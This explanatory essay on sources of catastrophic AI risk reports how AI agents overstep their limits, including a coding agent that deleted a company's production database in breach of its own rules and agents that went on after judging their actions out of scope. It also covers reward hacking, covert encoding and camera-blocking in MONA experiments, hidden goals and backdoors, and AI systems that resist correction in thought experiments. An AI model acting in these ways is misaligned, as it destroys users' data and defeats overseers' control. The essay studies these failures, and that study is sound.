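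Information about the organisation can therefore reveal more than the request does. In another of the five cases, a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further partly because a military institute would carry out work that the application described as civilian. Looking at requests over time can also help, because those in a weapons project may be alarming only when seen together. According to rud.is, this is one reason Anthropic wants to keep 30 days of data from its most capable models.

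Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work of this kind, so a classifier alone can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It now thinks it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has reason to trust. The developer then has to find out who the user is, as it would if the user had asked openly for a weapon.

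This policy hinders honest researchers. Fable 5 passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic plans to give trusted researchers access, but until it does, the people most hindered are mainly those with good purposes.

### When a dangerous design passes screening

A weapon design can also get past people who never used the AI. Suppose an AI produces a dangerous design that looks harmless, and a company that makes biological material to order screens it, finds no problem and fills the order. The company already has a standard against making dangerous things, and the design violates it. A perfect screen would have revealed the danger, so the harm depends on a verification failure by a third party.

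If the requester wanted a medicine and nobody foresaw that the design would be dangerous, both the requester and the screener have missed the danger. A requester who wanted a weapon got what they asked for, so only the screener has missed something. For a developer deciding how to prevent the harm, the screener's check matters more, because a requester who wants a weapon won't stop it.

Two of Anthropic's five cases, both involving research on new venoms and toxins, come close to this situation. Anthropic's classifier let most of the research through, but this was consistent with its design, which is meant to keep novices from known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The compounds in these cases were new, and none could spread from person to person.

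A closer look at the molecules would not have shown whether the work was dangerous, either. Several countries once pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines. Someone who understood such a compound perfectly would know that it could do both, but would still need to know what its maker planned. Screening can fail in the strict sense only when a design is dangerous by the screener's standard regardless of its maker's intent. Otherwise, whether the design is dangerous depends on the requester's purpose.

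Screening matters most for AI tools that nobody supervises. The International AI Safety Report found safeguards on only 3% of 375 specialised tools for designing or analysing biological molecules, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Among the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about 14% of the highest-performing tools, were fully open source. Anyone can run an open tool on their own computer, so no developer can refuse a request, and a later check on the design may be the last barrier.

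### Whether misuse needs separate treatment

DeepMind's scheme separates misuse from misalignment, but Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed dropping the distinction. Ngo offered this as a provocation, in a talk based on research at OpenAI. People misuse AI tools by doing harm with them, but they will misuse AI agents by telling them to go and do something harmful by themselves. After that instruction, events may look the same as if the agent had chosen the harm, and Ngo suspects that the instruction isn't the main thing to focus on.

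Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too. Developers need similar systems to monitor users and AI agents. An AI might behave well until some situation leads it to pursue a hidden goal. Such an AI resembles a model with a backdoor, so similar methods might detect both. Ngo also compares AI systems that send each other secret messages to people who write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its rules. In both cases, the developer has to stop an input from making an AI do something bad.

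The proposal fits worst when someone openly asks for a weapon, because the failure is then entirely in the first step. Some work that reduces accidents would increase this danger, since an AI that understands its users better and makes fewer mistakes would also design better weapons. But Anthropic's February finding supports Ngo. A model that knowingly helps with a chemical weapon serves a user's harmful goal and acts against its developer's wishes, and more reliable refusals would address both problems.

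When a requester hides the purpose of a weapons project, the same records can reveal the project spread over many requests or an agent's sabotage spread over many tasks. The investigations then require different methods, because a developer can examine a model's internals and test it thousands of times, but has to investigate a customer through information such as their employer and past work.

Ngo's case is strongest for screening, because a test that finds the danger in a design works equally well whether the design came from a terrorist, a scheming AI or a careless chemist. Ngo's replacement category is narrower. Ngo suggests treating people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately as one "misaligned coalition", regardless of who is in charge. The careless chemist isn't seeking power, so a policy aimed only at such coalitions would miss the danger in the chemist's design.

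Ngo also argues that policy should depend more on who the actors are than on whether a human or an AI leads them. Ngo thinks states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people often imagine terrorists building them with openly released AI. States will have AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, and open models might help defenders, so concern about states could favor open release, contrary to the usual argument.

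Anthropic's cases partly support this. All five involved working scientists, and several had links to state institutions or funding. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But some of these scientists went to a lot of trouble to use American models, which suggests that their alternatives were worse. In a project on bird flu, safeguards limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical. Restrictions can therefore limit what state-linked researchers get from AI, at least until their own countries' models are as good.

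## Autonomous plans that cause unintended harm

An AI agent can also do serious damage when nobody, including the agent, intends harm. It may overstep an incomplete request by doing something the user would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Or it may understand the goal but pursue it through a plan so long or complicated that people can't foresee its effects. Overstepping is much better documented because it already happens to ordinary companies.

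### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

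The agent, a tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it found login credentials that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It needed an access token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also be used to delete live data. Nine seconds after the agent sent a single request, the database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

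The next morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway later recovered all the data. Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious when creating one. Users of Railway's dashboard could already undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent used an older interface that deleted things immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay there.

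*Coding Agents Are Guessing* treats the incident as an example of an instruction that didn't specify its scope. Crane's account makes this less clear, because the agent had been given written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules. A model's explanation after the event may be only a plausible story. But if this one is right, the agent got a fact about the volume wrong and ignored a rule it knew, and neither is quite a misreading of what Crane wanted.

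### When a request leaves something out

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests what agents do with incomplete requests under controlled conditions. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench (July 2026), contains 69 families of routine software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They then varied the wording of each request in three ways:

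- **Clarity of intent**, with four levels, is how explicitly the request states what to do.
- **Certainty of target**, with four levels, is how precisely it identifies the thing to act on. A request at the vague end might refer to "the old one" when several things are old.
- **Blast radius**, with two levels, is how far a mistake would spread. The wording places the same action either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where nobody could undo the mistake.

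Each task therefore has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, so the 69 tasks produce 2,208 prompts. The files, tools and correct action stay the same in all 32, so the researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to the wording. After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed.

The main result is that agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract gives the higher range as a share of all runs, but the detailed results match the introduction, which gives it as a share of the runs in which the agent acted. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, acted in 48.1% of its runs and overstepped in 32.6% of all its runs, and 32.6 / 48.1 = 67.8%.

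The full figures cover five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and determines how it interacts with the user:

| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped (share of all runs) | Overstepped (share of runs with action) | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
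| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3% of all its runs, compared with 27.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. In runs where they acted, both models overstepped 55.8% of the time, so Haiku's lower overall rate came entirely from acting much less often.

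An unclear target reduced the agents' performance more than an unclear intention did. The share of their actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% when the request identified its target precisely to 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Making the intention less clear lowered the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what the user wants done with a named file, but it has to ask or guess if three branches fit the phrase "the old one".

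Warnings about consequences hardly restrained the agents. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or live ones, with about equal accuracy. The comparison had only two levels, so a blunter warning might have had more effect.

The harness strongly affected how often an agent asked for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question. The extra questions didn't reduce overstepping, which occurred in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. Correct actions were less common in Codex (15.5% of runs, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode), as were runs in which the agent just stopped or offered a plan (18.6%, compared with 25.7%). The model seems to have asked mostly about tasks that it would otherwise have done correctly or left undone, while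 still guessing on many of the others.

These percentages don't predict how often accidents happen at work, because the researchers deliberately left the requests incomplete and turned off the usual confirmation prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, and newer ones have surpassed them.

### When the request is ordinary but the agent does too much

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested agents on casual requests that they could complete without touching anything else. In one scenario, the user wants to tidy a folder of five files, of which two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested destroyed the credentials.

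Qu and colleagues generated 500 scenarios like this from a smaller set that experts had designed. Each contains traps, which are actions that go beyond what the user authorised. To check that a scenario could distinguish careful agents from careless ones, they ran a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent through it. They kept the scenario only if the cautious agent set off fewer traps than the overeager one and an agent could finish the task without setting off any.

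They then did about 7,500 runs, using six models in the four products, and applied fixed rules to decide whether an agent had overstepped. A human check of 50 runs found no missed violations, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which the researchers think they can fix.

A benchmark that states the limits too clearly can hide overstepping. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios, each with and without a paragraph about what the user consented to. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger benchmark, where many other features of the scenarios also varied. Written limits probably help, but the benefit may be modest, and Crane lost a database despite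 having them.

The harness had a larger effect than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Asking first didn't seem to reduce task completion. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, although the results for OpenHands exclude runs that timed out.

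Asking helped a lot in OpenHands, but the extra questions in Codex had no visible effect on overstepping. This may be because OpenHands builds the pause into the harness, whereas in Codex the model had to recognise when to ask, and a model that is confidently wrong about a file will not ask about it.

### Whether overstepping could cause a catastrophe

The PocketOS deletion harmed a small company and its customers for a few days. An agent that oversteps could cause a catastrophe only if it had access to something many lives depend on and did damage that people couldn't repair in time.

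Agents seem to be least reliable on the systems where mistakes spread furthest. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the proper scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs on tasks that change a single thing, depending on the type of task. The rate was 59.8% for tasks on systems that control deployment and network traffic, and 77.2% for tasks on systems that control infrastructure and monitoring, though the last figure is better read as a trend than a precise estimate. On these systems, an agent trying to change one service may have to edit a setting that many services share.

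An agent can finish this kind of damage before anyone can stop it, so noticing it quickly, the usual reason for optimism, may not prevent it. A missing database is harder to overlook than a subtle error in a safety assessment, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken nine seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another case, in which an agent deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. At that average rate of at least 400 files a second, a developer who stopped the agent after 30 seconds would still have lost about 12,000.

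How much people can save after such an accident therefore depends mostly on what they can undo. In the case of the 48,000 files, the agent also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again. The harm to a population that has gone without clean water can't be undone, however quickly the operators notice.

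People don't always act quickly on warning signs, either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's cybersecurity tests entered other companies' systems in July while pursuing their tasks. One team had seen early signs in late May, but OpenAI began to stop the tests only after an alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had also looked into an alert on 27 June and decided the test could go on.

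Widespread use of the same model could make a single wrong guess much more dangerous. Suppose a thousand water companies use copies of one model and send them the same incomplete maintenance notice. If the copies share a blind spot, they may all switch off the same type of safety system on the same day. Neighbouring companies that could have helped after a single accident would then be dealing with accidents of their own.

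None of this has happened, and the known cases are far less severe. They show that agents overstep often and that a single action can do damage before anyone can respond. Whether the damage could become catastrophic depends largely on the systems people connect agents to. A delay like Railway's 48 hours protects a database even if the agent is just as careless, but an operator can't pause every physical process for two days.

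### A plan that the owner of a vault can't follow

Better instructions and a habit of asking questions would do little to prevent harm from a plan that people can't understand. The standard example comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery, and the owner watches through a camera. The AI considers many sequences of actions for operating the machinery, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out one that it predicts will make the diamond look safe to people.

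If the sequence is simple, such as closing a door in front of a thief, the owner can see how it protects the diamond. But the AI may also find a sequence of thousands of small movements that no human can understand. These might trap the thief, or they might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The camera shows the same image in both cases, so the AI's method of choosing plans rates them equally.

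The owner's wish is clear, and the AI may understand it. To predict the image, the AI may also have to model the vault in enough detail to represent that the diamond is gone. The owner can install more cameras, but the AI may then find a sequence of actions that produces the right image on all of them.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore ask how people could get the AI to reveal what it knows. One approach is to train an extra part of the system, which they call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases where they already know the answer. But a reporter could do equally well in training by giving the answer that matches the AI's knowledge or by giving the answer that a person watching the camera would believe. These answers are the same in every case that people can judge for themselves, but they differ when the camera misleads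 people, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

The three researchers considered many ways to favour honest reporting and found a possible counterexample to each. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so the counterexamples don't show that a reporter would usually learn to mislead.

In other cases the AI itself doesn't know what its plan will do. Suppose that each step of a plan has a 0.1% chance of a harmful side effect that neither the AI nor anyone else can predict, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such effect is about 1% for a plan with ten steps. For a plan with a thousand steps, it is

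1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

An honest reporter would save the diamond by telling someone what the AI already knew. But neither an honest reporter nor Shah and colleagues' informed oversight would help with these side effects.

### Systems that improve what people can measure

Christiano described a slower version of the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its scenario "You get what you measure", AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals. Modern AI learns largely by trial and error, which works best when people can measure success soon after each attempt. It is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have learned the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than to find out how many crimes took place.

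At first, the measure and the real goal improve together. An AI system that advises the police on reducing reported crime will probably start by suggesting ways to prevent crimes. Once it has used up the easy ones, it may lower the figure further by discouraging victims from reporting crimes or by giving the public a false sense of security. Officials who notice this can choose a better measure or forbid the tactic. But each correction depends on people understanding what the system is doing, and Christiano expects them to fall behind as society relies more on such systems. People would lose control gradually, and there might never be a moment when it was obvious to everyone that something had gone wrong.

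A deleted database is easy to notice because customers can't find their bookings. In Christiano's account, however, the damage can grow for years because the AI has learned to improve the figures that ought to reveal the problem.

Christiano's scenario is a forecast based on an argument about how AI systems learn, not on measurements. Institutions have always worked with flawed measures, and they have ways to find out when the figures are misleading. A victim survey can reveal crimes that nobody reported to the police, and a journalist can talk to the victims. For his scenario to happen, these independent sources would also have to become unreliable or too slow to matter. That is more plausible if AI systems also run the surveys and write the news, and if each has its own measure to improve.

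Some of the harm in this account wouldn't depend on misread goals or undetected bad outputs. If a company's owners want profit and don't mind that their AI earns it by manipulating customers, the AI hasn't misread their goal, and the owners know what it is doing.

### Approving one step at a time

If the danger lies in plans that people can't understand, developers could train agents to take only steps whose purpose people can see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *MONA* (2025), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

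In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action partly because of the rewards that come after it. If r₁ is the reward for the current step and r₂, r₃ and so on are the later rewards, the agent learns to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth taking if it sets up a large reward later. Agents learn useful long plans in this way, but they can learn to deceive people in the same way. With MONA, the agent learns to maximise only

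r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's approval of the current step. The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, because later rewards drop out. The approval isn't, because the overseer considers whether the step is likely to be useful in the long run.

One of the experiments resembles the vault. An agent in a simple grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects this. The agent earns a reward for every box it pushes in, so it can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box.

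Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9, that the honest action of pushing one box straight into the hole earns 1, and that blocking the camera earns nothing at first but 3 on the next step. Under ordinary training, the honest action is worth 1 and the blocking action is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent learns to block the camera. With MONA, if an overseer gives the honest action an approval of 1 and the blocking action an approval of −1, the honest action is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the blocking action is worth 0 − 1 = −1. The overseer can disapprove of the blocking action without working out what the agent would do next, as long as it sees no good reason for a box to be there.

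In the experiment, the agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended. The other two experiments used language models. In one, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed the tests. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it wrote better tests and more often wrote correct programs.

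In the remaining experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. The reward favoured decisions biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to covertly encode the nationality in the summary, but MONA did not.

These tests were small, and the researchers knew which trick to look for, but the results show that the method can remove an incentive for multi-step deception. The method doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step that the overseer misjudges, or from acting on a bad aim it acquired in some other way. The overseer must also approve the agent's actions before seeing how the plan turns out. If overseers waited and approved whatever had led to a good-looking result, training would again favour blocking the camera.

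The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn strategies whose value only becomes clear from the results. Suppose a Go program discovers a move that strong players consider a mistake but that wins the game fifty moves later. Ordinary training would reinforce the move because of the win, but a MONA overseer would mark it down, and the program would stop playing it. The agent can still outperform its overseer, since it is often easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. But the developer gives up some of the agent's ability in exchange for safety, which may be hard to accept if competitors don't do the same.

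An overseer who approves each step separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. Suppose an office has two copies of a contract, one on the shared drive and one in the archive. Deleting either copy is reasonable while the other exists, so an overseer who judges both deletions against the same list of files will approve both, and the office will lose the contract. Updating the list after each deletion would prevent this, but in a plan with thousands of steps the important combinations may be much harder to spot.

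### When a question would have been enough

Like the loss of the office lease, harm from overstepping an incomplete request usually depends on both failures. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" and it picks the wrong one, the agent could have avoided the mistake by asking which branch the user meant, and the user could have answered in a few words.

Asking for permission might not have saved the PocketOS database. If the agent had asked, "May I delete this volume?", Crane would probably have wanted to know why. But the agent apparently assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. If it had asked, "May I delete the staging volume?", Crane might well have agreed, because the question would have repeated the agent's mistake. A warning from Railway that the volume held live data would have been more useful, since it wouldn't have depended on the agent's assumption.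 Crane wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message.

A perfect check before the deletion would have saved the database whatever the agent believed, so the loss depended at least on verification failure. It also depended on intent misunderstanding if the agent thought its rules allowed the deletion, but according to the agent's explanation, it knew the rules didn't allow it.

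In the case of the 48,000 files, asking what the developer wanted would have been useless, because the developer would have told the agent to go ahead. The agent was rebuilding a test environment, as the job required, but it mistook links to live folders for ordinary folders inside that environment. This was an honest factual error, and the harm depended on verification failing to catch it.

Some agents in OpenAI's tests reasoned that what they were doing was probably outside the scope of the task, and then continued. Knowing the limits better wouldn't have changed their behavior much. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for asking or stopping when a task turns out to be impossible, which addresses their willingness to respect limits rather than their understanding of them.

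Even a well-chosen question helps only if the user reads it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts were no doubt for harmless actions, but a user who has just approved fifty may not read the next one closely. Agents would do better to ask rarely, about actions that people can't undo, and to say what would be lost.

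Harm from a plan that people can't follow depends on verification failure. The vault's owner can tell the AI repeatedly that the diamond must stay where it is and still be unable to judge the plan. The owner needs to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, and the answer helps only if it is honest. If the plan would also poison a river that nobody has connected with the vault, neither the owner nor the AI will know to ask about the river.

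## The case that misread goals carry most of the risk

The case for misread goals as the main source of catastrophic risk starts from how much people leave out of their requests. They don't mention most of what they care about, and a powerful enough AI might sacrifice any of it. For example, a vault owner who asks an AI to guard a diamond won't tell it not to poison a river, because it doesn't occur to anyone that guarding a diamond could do that.

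### Midas and the Outcome Pump

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the risk from misread goals the King Midas problem. In the legend, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then finds that he can't eat or drink. In Ovid's version, the god who granted the wish lets Midas wash the power away in a river. Russell worries about AI systems that pursue a badly stated goal so capably that people can't withdraw it.

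Russell also puts the problem mathematically. If a system's goal depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, even if people care about them. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of water between a valley's farms and its households. The residents need both food and drinking water, so let their welfare be the product of the two amounts. The only goal they give the AI is to grow as much food as possible.

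| Water for farms | Water for households | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the farms start with 30 units and the AI can move only 20 more, the order makes the residents better off, but an AI that can move all the water leaves them with nothing to drink. The order is the same in both cases, so a request's success with a weak system is poor evidence that it will be safe with a strong one.

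In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user identifies her with a photo and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

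The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and strongly avoids futures in which the user presses it. This should rule out results that the user would hate, but a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. An AI with a badly stated goal might likewise avoid correction by stopping people from raising valid objections.

Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because the mother may then fall from a window and break her neck. The user also cares about her health and state of mind, and would rather the family dog survived. Suppose a plan puts 100 such things at stake, and a careful user has a 99% chance of remembering to mention each one. If those chances are independent, the user has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of mentioning them all. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", except with a genie too weak to do much harm.

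The argument has five steps:

1. People state only a small part of what they want.
2. A powerful AI considers far more plans than people can, and chooses one that does very well on the stated goal.
3. That plan often sacrifices things the request left out.
4. If people stopped the AI, it would do worse on the stated goal, so it acts to prevent them from stopping it.
5. The loss is therefore permanent.

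The first step also gives a reason to doubt that checking will catch the mistake. Yudkowsky points out that people don't consider the plans they would hate most. Someone who never thought of a danger when making a request may not look for it when reviewing the result. In the earlier invented example, an AI misread 200 of 10,000 requests, and the check caught nine in ten of those misreadings. If it caught only half, 100 misreadings would get through, compared with 40 pieces of bad work that the AI did despite understanding the request. Misreadings would then account for 71% of the harmful results instead of 33%.

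How far this applies depends on what the reviewer sees. Nobody would approve a rescue plan that listed "explode the gas main" as a step, even if they hadn't thought about explosions beforehand. They would be more likely to approve the same plan if it described only the pipes and valves involved.

### What language models changed

Language models, unlike the Outcome Pump, have a good deal of common sense. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make people more optimistic about one part of the problem. His main targets were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

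Barnett's argument concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to give a machine a usable way of telling good outcomes from bad ones. He doesn't claim that MIRI predicted advanced AI would fail to understand human values. Understanding alone doesn't solve the problem, since an AI might know which outcomes people want and then lie about them or say nothing. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to a model and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's.

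A designer could then connect this judge to a machine like the Outcome Pump. The user wouldn't have to list everything that mattered about the mother, because the judge would already rate an explosion as a terrible result. On this view, the complexity of human values shows that machines have to learn them from data, as language models learned common sense, but not that alignment is hard.

MIRI researchers reply that the main difficulty was always getting an AI to care about what people want. They said so before GPT-4 existed, in a 2017 research agenda that Barnett himself quotes. It says that building a system "intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals" isn't enough, and compares such a system to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and keep using contraceptives. In a May 2024 preface, Yudkowsky added that the essay about wishes concerned how much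 information human values contain, and so how much a designer must get an AI to want, not what an AI could understand.

Barnett accepts that getting an AI to care is a separate problem, but thinks MIRI used to present both problems as hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early.

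Barnett seems right that language models have weakened the argument that AI will miss people's unstated wishes. A current model would interpret a request to fill a cauldron as a request to do so without causing a flood. But the agents in UnderSpecBench still overstepped, often because they lacked facts about their specific situation that a general understanding of human values can't supply.

A judge as good as an ordinary person may also be too weak to guide a very powerful search. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. That error rate would be excellent for a person reviewing a few hundred plans, but if a machine searches through a billion harmful plans, about a thousand will pass, and some of these may score higher than any honest plan. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand much more than human-level judgement, which is fair if the question is whether a machine can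 learn what people value. But human-level judgement may not be enough if people rely on the machine to reject every disastrous plan, and any disastrous plan it approves is a verification failure.

### Knowing what people want and doing something else

MIRI's agenda describes a hypothetical superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. If it does so because it doesn't realise that people object to kidnapping, this is intent misunderstanding, and a correct reading of the request would prevent the kidnappings.

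The system may instead know that people object, but pursue only the number of cures because of how its developers trained it. Explaining the request again would not help in that case. If someone who saw the whole plan could have stopped it in time, the harm depends on verification failure.

The same applies to the AI in Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, which follows the goal in its code exactly, long after it has become clever enough to see that its programmers meant something else. The programmers can't just add "do what we meant", because they would have to express that in code as well. According to Barnett, people often misread the title to mean that the genie ignores its instructions.

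The Outcome Pump is different because it has no aims apart from the user's input. If that input captured everything the user wanted, the mother would survive, so her death depends on a misread goal. Her death also depends on a verification failure if a check against the user's real wishes would have revealed the explosion in time.

Given this distinction, much of what people usually cite for the position does not support it. King Midas and the burning building are stories about misread goals, but MIRI now worries mostly about AI that understands what people want and pursues something else. Some agents have already behaved a little like this, including those in OpenAI's tests that continued after reasoning that their actions were probably out of scope.

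The trouble with such a system can reasonably be traced to a training objective that its developers stated badly, and this matters to whoever designs the next training run. But counting that as a misread goal stretches the term to cover nearly every kind of misalignment, including sabotage. The claim that misread goals carry most of the risk would then be of little use to a developer deciding whether to work on clearer requests or better checks.

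### Flawed requirements in engineering accidents

Safety engineers have decades of evidence about what happens when people build the wrong thing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed incidents in which industrial control systems had failed. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the analysis from the first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents as percentages, and these match the following whole numbers:

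| Primary cause | Reported share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

(Seven out of 34 is 20.6%, so someone probably rounded it down to make the column sum to 100%.)

Specification was the leading cause, but it didn't cause most of the incidents. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly range from about 29% to 61%. They probably weren't, because HSE wanted case studies that would show readers how to prevent obvious defects.

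O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a typical flaw of this kind. A plant's firefighting water supply had an alarm that sounded when the pressure fell. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent. The designers had specified an alarm for low pressure, but they wanted to know whether water was available.

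*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) gives more detailed evidence from 387 errors in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 (54%) could have had significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Lutz traced each fault in the program back to a human mistake and then to a weakness in how the teams worked. The dangerous errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, while the others more often came from the design phase. In nearly half of the dangerous errors that involved a failure to recognise a requirement, nobody had written the requirement down.

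Engineers found all 387 errors during testing, although people sometimes cite these figures as if they described accidents. The figures show that mistakes about requirements can be especially dangerous and that people can catch many of them before launch.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the strongest claim in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. She writes that almost all software-related aerospace accidents have involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's engineers knew that the sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't include this. The software probably treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

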